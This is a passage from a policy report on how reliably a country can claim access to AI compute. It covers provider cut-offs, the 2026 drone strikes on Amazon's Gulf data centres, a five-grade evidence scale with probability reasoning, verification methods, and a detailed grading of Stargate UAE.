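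Nayara reduced output at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. The services Microsoft suspended were mostly office software, not AI chips. The case still matters for compute because a provider also controls a rented cluster through the customer's account.

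The quick restoration suggests that a local court can help when the provider has a subsidiary in the country, but Microsoft may have had other reasons to restore access. A ministry negotiating a contract should check where it would have to bring a dispute. Many AWS customers, for example, must go to arbitration, in some cases abroad.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Early on 1 March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reports that Amazon urged customers to move their work to other regions immediately. TeleGeography's *War in the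 Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* lists outages at three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery service.

On 30 April Amazon warned of several more months of disruption and kept billing suspended, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). On 15 September it announced that some of the losses were permanent. It could not recover anything that customers had stored only in the UAE zone mec1-az2 or only in the Bahrain region. The UAE region has three zones, each made up of one or more data centres, and Amazon was still working on the other two. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that Amazon would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

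Customers who moved early did much better. Bahrain's first zone failed in March, and the whole region went offline when its second failed in April. Most customers had left between the two failures, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Neither report gives the number of AI chips, so the loss can't be converted into chip-hours.

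Nobody used a right to withdraw in this case, so a calculation of firm access would have missed it. If a strike destroyed Country A's site, the ministry's 8,748,000 firm chip-hours would fall to zero, and a force majeure clause like Amazon's would leave it without compensation. The only protection is a second site. A contract for a quantity of service can therefore be more useful than a lease on particular machines, even though it is a weaker legal right, because the customer can get the same service from another region, while leased machines are lost with the building.

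States that run their own systems have a harder time moving their work elsewhere. In EnterpriseAM's report on Gulf computing, Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory asks where a state would move its work if it had no global cloud company behind it. Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, in a data centre that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval. This kind of "digital embassy" protects the data, but it would not provide 4,050 spare AI chips to run the work on.

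In *Sovereign 2.0*, Stark and Wilkie (2026) use the strikes to argue that local hosting does not determine who can keep a service running. They ask who has the authority to redirect traffic, approve emergency changes and control the encryption keys. Country A's ministry would therefore need to keep copies of its models and data at another site and decide in advance who may restart the work there.

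The operator's nationality may also affect the risk of physical attack. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit an Amazon site in Bahrain because it helped provide intelligence to the US military, according to EnterpriseAM. If that was the real motive, banks and delivery companies lost service because they used the same supplier as the US military.

### Whether commercial interest makes cut-offs unlikely

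Some analysts think cut-offs are unlikely because suppliers would lose money. In the EnterpriseAM report, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute describes "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies) and finds a complete reversal of American policy hard to imagine. The Gulf does have strong ties to American companies. They are building large sites there, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

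The cases above give this argument some support. Anthropic publicly opposed the directive and got international access to Fable restored within three weeks. Microsoft restored Nayara's services while still discussing the matter with the EU. Cloud companies have a huge number of customers, and very few known cases resemble Nayara's, so any one customer's chance of losing service in a given year is probably small.

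But Anthropic and Microsoft both stopped despite having a commercial reason to continue. A supplier's interest affects its own choices much more than it affects a government order or a drone attack. Anthropic disabled models that it said were deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and no customer of Country A's size could give it a comparable reason to resist. The Gulf states' investments may give them influence in Washington that a ministry renting 4,050 chips would not have.

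Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and then kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Russia and China invested in theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski expect assurances about AI to be even less credible, because the suppliers are private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as their home government. The comparison explains why governments pay to avoid dependence, but it is not evidence that a cut-off is likely.

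An operator may also end a contract for commercial reasons. Suppose the ministry pays $2 per chip-hour and a shortage pushes the market price to $3. The operator could earn an extra $35.5 million a year by giving notice and renting the 4,050 chips to someone else. The ministry would have to replace them during the shortage. Several of the British projects that stalled in 2026 had commercial partners that had expected to profit from them.

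The ministry can test the argument by asking for a longer notice period. An operator that expects to keep the contract gives up little by agreeing to 12 months, which would raise firm access to 35,478,000 chip-hours. If the operator refuses or wants a much higher price, the ministry learns that it values its freedom to leave.

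## Grading a whole claim, with Stargate UAE as the example

Country A's headline figure was 100,000 chips, but its cluster has 40,500 usable chips, the national programmes have 4,050 of them, and only 90 days of that access are firm. Comparing such a claim with another country's requires a single scale that runs from the press release to the finished computing job. Stargate UAE, a data centre that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners, is a good real case for trying out the scale, because the public record contains ambitious promises and very little direct evidence.

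### Five grades

| Grade | What the claimant has shown | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announced | Somebody with the means to build the cluster plans to do so | A dated statement that names a site and a quantity |
| 2. Built | The building, power supply and chips are in place | A recent image or completion certificate, plus delivery records for the chips |
| 3. Running | Jobs can run on a stated number of chips | A dated sign of operation from someone other than the owner, such as a meter reading or a customer's statement |
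| 4. Legally usable | The named national actor has a right to a stated share, and export rules allow it | A contract or published allocation that gives the holder, the amount and the end date |
| 5. Shown in use | The national actor has run its own work there | Logs, invoices or results that identify both the user and the machine |

A claim gets a grade only if it also passes the tests for every lower grade. If a ministry has a signed contract for chips in an unfinished building, the claim is still at grade 1, although the contract will matter once the chips arrive. A claim that a country's universities have access to compute can't get past grade 3 if it is based on a foreign company's private cluster there, even if the cluster has run at full power for years.

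Each grade also needs an amount and a date. A professor who ran a job on eight chips has shown use of only those eight. If logs show that Country A's programmes have used 1,000 of their 4,050 chips, the claim is at grade 5 for 1,000 chips and grade 4 for the other 3,050. The date matters because grades can fall, as they did overnight for the Amazon data centres that drones hit in March.

### The weakest part

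A complete claim is a series of statements that must all be true, so it can't be more probable than its least probable part. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that Country A's cluster is built. If it is built, the analyst is 95% sure that it is running, and if it is running, 90% sure that the export permission is valid. But the only evidence of the ministry's reserved share is a press release, which the analyst gives a 50% chance of being right. The chance that the whole claim is true is:

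`0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.41`

Better satellite images might raise the first two figures to 99%, but the result would only reach 44%. If a copy of the contract raised the last figure to 95%, the result would be 77%. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the weakest part of the claim, even though images are often easier to get than contracts.

Amounts follow the same rule. If the contract promises 4,050 chips and the substation can power only 3,000, the ministry has 3,000.

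### Counting sources

Several reports can seem to confirm one another when they all come from the same origin. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, and it is common in coverage of Stargate UAE. In October 2025 a G42 spokesperson expected the first 200 megawatts to be complete by 2026, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. A year later, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported the same expectation from the same company, still without a specific date, so the two articles count as one source for the opening date.

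The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that the infrastructure could "serve roughly half the world's population". G42's chief executive has given the same figure, about four billion people, for its potential reach. EconoTimes points out that this is an estimate of reach with no published method, and that G42's announcement names no overseas customers.

Repetition can also strengthen the wording of a story without adding evidence. On 11 September 2026, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plan for the site after the Iranian attacks (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Four of six anonymous sources expected the project to become a network of data centres around the country, but Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus*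 (2026) cites the Reuters story and gives no sources of its own for the change, but it describes the UAE as "abandoning" the original plan, which goes further than Reuters did.

The six people in the Reuters story may not be independent sources either. They included executives briefed on the discussions, and several could have heard the same briefing. Sources are independent if they would be wrong for different reasons. For example, a planner who attended the meetings might misremember them, while a satellite analyst might misread a shadow.

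### Reasons to overstate or hide

Companies that want investors or customers have reason to give large numbers and early dates, as do ministers. Military users, and operators with confidential tenants, may prefer to hide capacity. G42 now has both motives, because it wants to sell AI services abroad and because Iran's armed forces released a video in April that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. If G42 publishes little about the site this winter, that will be weak evidence of how much capacity the site has.

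A biased source can still give a useful upper limit. If a promoter who wants to quote the largest possible number promises only 200 megawatts for 2026, the real figure is very unlikely to be higher. Statements against a source's interest deserve extra weight. G42 told Varghese that the rest of the cluster and the wider campus had no confirmed completion dates. Because that made the project look less advanced, it is more credible than the 2026 date.

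### Words for uncertainty

Intelligence agencies have had to standardize words like "probably" so that different readers understand them the same way. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standard for American agencies, assigns a probability range to each of seven terms. British agencies use a similar scale, the probability yardstick.

| ICD 203 | Chance | British yardstick | Chance |
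|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The scales differ in the middle. The 41% chance that Country A's ministry can use its chips is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so a report should state which scale it uses.

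Under the American directive, analysts should also separate likelihood from confidence, and should not put the two in the same sentence. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, while confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind the judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but one who gives a cluster an even chance of running on the basis of one old photograph should have low confidence in that judgement.

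Auditors distinguish between two levels of assurance. In a full audit of a company's accounts, they give "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, and state an opinion that the accounts are right. In a lighter review, they give "limited assurance" and report only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. If a government announces that an independent firm has "reviewed" its compute figures, a reader should find out which level of assurance the firm gave.

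Auditors also test separately whether an asset exists, whether the company has rights to it, and whether the list of assets is complete. To test existence, they pick an item from the list and look for it in the warehouse. To test completeness, they pick an item in the warehouse and look for it on the list. Country A's ministry needs to prove only that the chips exist and that it has rights to them. An inspector who has to find undeclared clusters also needs to test whether the list is complete, which is much harder because nobody can supply a list of the warehouses a government has hidden.

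### Direct proof

The simplest way to prove access is to run a job. An official could log in with the ministry's own account, ask for all 4,050 chips and run a standard training program for a day. This would use 97,200 chip-hours, or less than 0.3% of a year's supply. The result would show how many chips the operator provided, how long the job waited and how fast it ran, but it would prove access only on that day. An operator who knew the date could clear other customers' jobs, so the official should run the test unannounced and repeat it when the cluster is full.

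A tenant may also be able to check where its rented chips are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that needs no special permission from the cloud company. It identifies a chip by its physical characteristics, then times messages between the chip and a computer at a known location. No message can travel faster than light, so the timing sets a maximum distance:

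`Maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × κ × c`

Here c is the speed of light and κ is the fraction of it at which signals travel, about two-thirds in optical fibre. A round trip of 2 milliseconds means the chip is within about 200 kilometres. A long delay doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the operator can slow its replies on purpose. The operator can also refuse the test, so the method mainly suits cooperative operators. A claimant that wants to prove its rented chips are in the country should be able to find a cooperative operator.

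Usage logs cover a longer period than a test. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of the compute that cloud companies supply to each customer, using the cluster's allocation logs, billing records and usage data. The calculation is:

`Compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips`

Suppose a university used 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip averaged 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total is 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000, or about 10²⁴ operations. This total measures how much work the university did, but not how many chips it could have had on its busiest day. The paper treats the capacity available at a given moment as a separate measure, which is the one a crisis planner needs. Under the proposal, cloud companies would report each customer's total twice a year to BIS, the US export-control agency,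 or to accredited auditors. Because the logs come from the operator, an auditor should compare them with invoices, which the customer also holds.

Chip records and inspections prove that hardware exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry of chip owners and locations, backed by visits in which inspectors look for a random sample of the listed chips. The sample can be small. If 5% of Country A's 60,000 installed chips were missing, an inspector who checked 59 serial numbers at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap:

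`1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95`

Inspectors would have to return, or leave cameras, to know that the chips stayed there. The American government already has a BIS export control officer in the UAE, according to the July rule in the Federal Register. That officer looks at whether sensitive goods end up with the wrong people. An inspection for that purpose could confirm that G42 still has its chips without showing whether an Emirati university has ever used one.

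### What treaty research adds

Researchers who study AI treaties have worked out in detail how an outsider could check the use of a cluster. They have to plan for a country that breaks a treaty and wants to hide what it does with the chips, whereas a country that claims access has reason to offer evidence that it can use them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate two tasks. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of compute are what the owner says, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews as well as earlier research, describes six layers of verification:

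- Security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips do.
- Network taps that intercept the data passing between chips.
- Sensors outside the chips that measure quantities such as power use.
- Whistleblower programmes.
- Interviews with staff.
- National intelligence work.

Whistleblower programmes are ready to use, and interviews have plenty of precedent, though nobody knows how well either would work against a state that vetted its staff for loyalty. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to all six layers. The Federation of American Scientists sees satellite images as one method among several for future agreements.

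Idle capacity is a particular problem for verifying a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre declares its jobs and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden one. Country A's 92 million unused chip-hours a year would be enough for about 34 training runs the size of SK Telecom's A.X K1, so an inspector would need proof that those chip-hours went unused.

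Two proposals could help with this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector record short, timestamped mathematical fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The owner would later have to show that its declared jobs match the fingerprints. The paper leaves open which jobs a treaty should allow. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current a chip draws, using measurements from an Nvidia H200. A method that works on one chip in a laboratory would still have to work on tens of thousands of chips whose owner is trying to fool it.

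Ansari found in April 2026 that proposals for AI treaties all depend on technology that does not yet meet the standard governments would need, including ways to meter compute on the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in late 2024 that secure location checks built into chips were at least two years away. Physical inspections are feasible today, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

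Even a perfect version of these tools would not settle a claim of national access. A sensor might show that a chip is training a model, but a reader would still need the contract and the login records to tell whether the person who ordered the training works for Country A's science ministry.

### Matching the standard to the decision

The right standard of proof depends on which mistake would cost more. The table applies four purposes to Country A.

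| Purpose | Mistake to avoid | Grade to ask for | Figure to use for Country A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget decision | Paying for chips that never arrive | Legally usable, before the final payment | 4,050 reserved chips |
| Crisis plan | Relying on chips that another user will get | Shown in use, including when the cluster is full | 8.7 million firm chip-hours |
| Export-control judgement | Missing capacity that a restricted company can use | Running, with only a suspicion of who the user is | Up to 24,300 chips |
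| Treaty | Missing chips that a state could use in secret | Built, whether or not the chips have power | 60,000 installed chips |

A finance ministry often has to commit money before a cluster exists, so it cannot demand grade 5 at the start. It can pay in stages, with a large part of the money due only when engineers accept the working chips and the contract gives a national body its share. A 41% chance of success might be acceptable for a small grant but far too low for a billion-dollar one.

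Crisis planners should be stricter. They need firm access, a high rank in a shortage and a second site.

Export-control officials have the opposite concern, because an official who waits to be certain that Country A's foreign tenant is Chinese-owned could miss a rental of 24,300 chips. A "realistic possibility" of Chinese ownership is a good reason to ask the operator for its customer list, but a penalty should require much better evidence. Treaty inspectors would count even the 15,000 chips without electricity, because a new substation could bring them into use within months.

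### When the contract is secret

Most large compute contracts are confidential, and governments have good reasons not to publish details of military clusters. A critic could therefore argue that if grade 4 requires a contract, nearly every important claim will get grade 3, and the scale won't help anyone choose between them.

The critic is partly right. The scale favours countries, such as Britain, that publish more about their chips. A low grade for a secretive country is weak evidence that it has little compute. An analyst should therefore give two numbers: the amount of compute that the evidence establishes and the largest amount consistent with it. For a secretive country, these may be very far apart.

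But secrecy rarely rules out every check. The ministry could let an auditor read the contract and publish four facts from it without revealing the price: the holder, the amount, the end date and the holder's priority in a shortage. A parliamentary committee could hear the rest in private, and the ministry could publish the result of a test job without mentioning the contract. If a government quotes a chip count in public to win support but refuses all of these checks, it is fair to give its claim a low grade.

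### Three sizes of Stargate UAE

The name Stargate UAE strictly refers to a planned 1-gigawatt cluster, which is part of the 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus project. The cluster's first phase is 200 megawatts, which is 20% of the cluster and 4% of the campus.

News reports often confuse the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster with the 5-gigawatt campus. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) refers to "the 5-gigawatt Stargate UAE" and quotes the minister, Omar Al Olama, describing a campus that will cost more than $30 billion. Reuters gives $30 billion as the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster. Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion for the cluster, and at that rate the whole campus would cost about $190 billion, so the $30 billion figure fits the cluster much better.

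Electricity is another reason to treat the campus as a distant plan. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### What is running in Abu Dhabi

No public evidence confirms that any part of Stargate UAE is running. Epoch AI's entry of 23 November 2026, the latest dated assessment, lists the site as under construction, with no working chips. Epoch AI projects that the first two buildings will start running on 1 December, with 200 megawatts and about 253,000 H100-equivalents. That would be roughly 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

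Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image of Stargate UAE dates from 16 November 2025, so its projection relies on a comparison with another site. The image showed two partly constructed buildings and no clear sign of others. Epoch AI judged them to be three to six months behind the data centre that Khazna, G42's data centre company, was building in Ajman, but progressing faster. It therefore expected both sites to be ready in December 2026, although the Ajman site was itself more than a year late.

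Later reports come mostly from people with a stake in the project. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) quotes the ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, as saying in May that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived in the country and that the first 200 megawatts would be online "very soon". The article doesn't give the number of chips or their destination, and other data centres in the UAE also need chips. In June, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), which reads like an advertisement for a free zone, gave the third quarter as the expected completion date for the first phase. That quarter ended without a confirmed opening. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the phase as almost finished and quoted an unnamed executive of a state AI company, who said that work had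 never stopped during the war.

If the buildings were nearly finished in October, installing the servers may take more time. At Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch AI allowed three months between the end of structural work and the start of operation. The same interval would put the Abu Dhabi opening in January 2027 or later, although Khazna could install servers in one hall while builders finish the next.

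In ICD 203 terms, both buildings are likely to be structurally complete, and the full 200 megawatts is unlikely to be in service by the end of 2026. Confidence in both judgements is low because the last clear image is more than a year old and nearly all newer statements come from the project's supporters. A new commercial image, costing a few thousand dollars, would allow much firmer judgements.

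### Tenants and Emirati users

Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. According to EconoTimes, G42 says it is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. If this is correct, an Emirati company will own the hardware while two American companies control who can log in. G42's controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the state may have influence that is not written into any contract.

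The export permissions could change who owns later chips. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, but G42 may lose its approval to import chips without a licence after 6 April 2027 unless it becomes a US company or successfully applies to BIS to keep the approval. OpenAI's and Oracle's approvals have no end date. If G42 loses its approval, the simplest way to fill the other 800 megawatts might be for the American partners to buy the chips, which would leave the UAE as host and landlord.

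The least documented part of the claim is what the UAE itself may use of the cluster. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster will have enough capacity to connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. He was describing the cluster's size, not anyone's share of it. Connecting to a model also means using a service that OpenAI controls, which is a weaker position than having chips to train one's own. The July rule lets government agencies import AI servers without a licence but does not entitle them to time on this cluster.

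Two recent announcements are good evidence that Emirati organisations will use OpenAI's products. On 2 November, G42, OpenAI and the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership in which ADNOC will use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate production and commercial work, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, mentions four agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi entities, covering government, energy, investment and technology. Neither article ties the products to chips in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI could serve them from Texas.

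The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud has only about 4,000 chips, but a government department sponsors it, so an Emirati agency is more likely to get compute there than at Stargate UAE. Neither project's access terms are public, though.

### If the campus becomes a network

The reported redesign would mainly affect the other 4 gigawatts of the campus. An industry executive and another person briefed on the plans told Reuters that the first phase would go ahead, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Officials were considering underground sites for the rest, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and the project's details were under continuous review. The two accounts could both be true, since the first phase can stay on schedule while officials rethink the later ones.

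If the reports are right, "a 5-gigawatt campus" would no longer refer to a single place that outsiders could look for. Analysts would need a list of sites, and underground ones would be harder to photograph. Scattered data centres would struggle to share a single training run, but a government could keep some services going after a strike on one of them. A dispersed network might therefore deserve a lower rating for training and a higher one for use in a crisis.

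### The grades

| Part of the claim | Best evidence | Grade on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW campus | Official plans, reportedly under revision | Announced |
| Remaining 800 MW of the cluster | A plan without a confirmed completion date from G42 | Announced |
| First 200 MW | Two buildings under construction in November 2025; later claims that they are almost finished | Announced, with construction well advanced |
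| Chips for the first phase | An ambassador's statement that some chips are in the country | Announced |
| OpenAI's right to use the cluster | Export approval; no published contract | Not established beyond the announcement |
| UAE government's right to use the cluster | No published share, price or date | Not established |
| Use by any Emirati body | Agreements for OpenAI products, with no link to this site | Not established |

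The claim "the UAE has access to a 5-gigawatt AI campus" therefore gets grade 1. The narrower claim that G42 is building a 200-megawatt first phase for OpenAI is much better supported, but it also stays at grade 1 until somebody shows that the buildings are finished and contain the chips.

The first phase could rise two grades within weeks if a new image showed working cooling equipment and OpenAI confirmed that it was running jobs there. That would be good evidence that OpenAI has compute in Abu Dhabi. The claim about the UAE would reach grade 4 only if G42 or the government named an Emirati body and published its share of the chips and the date that share ends.
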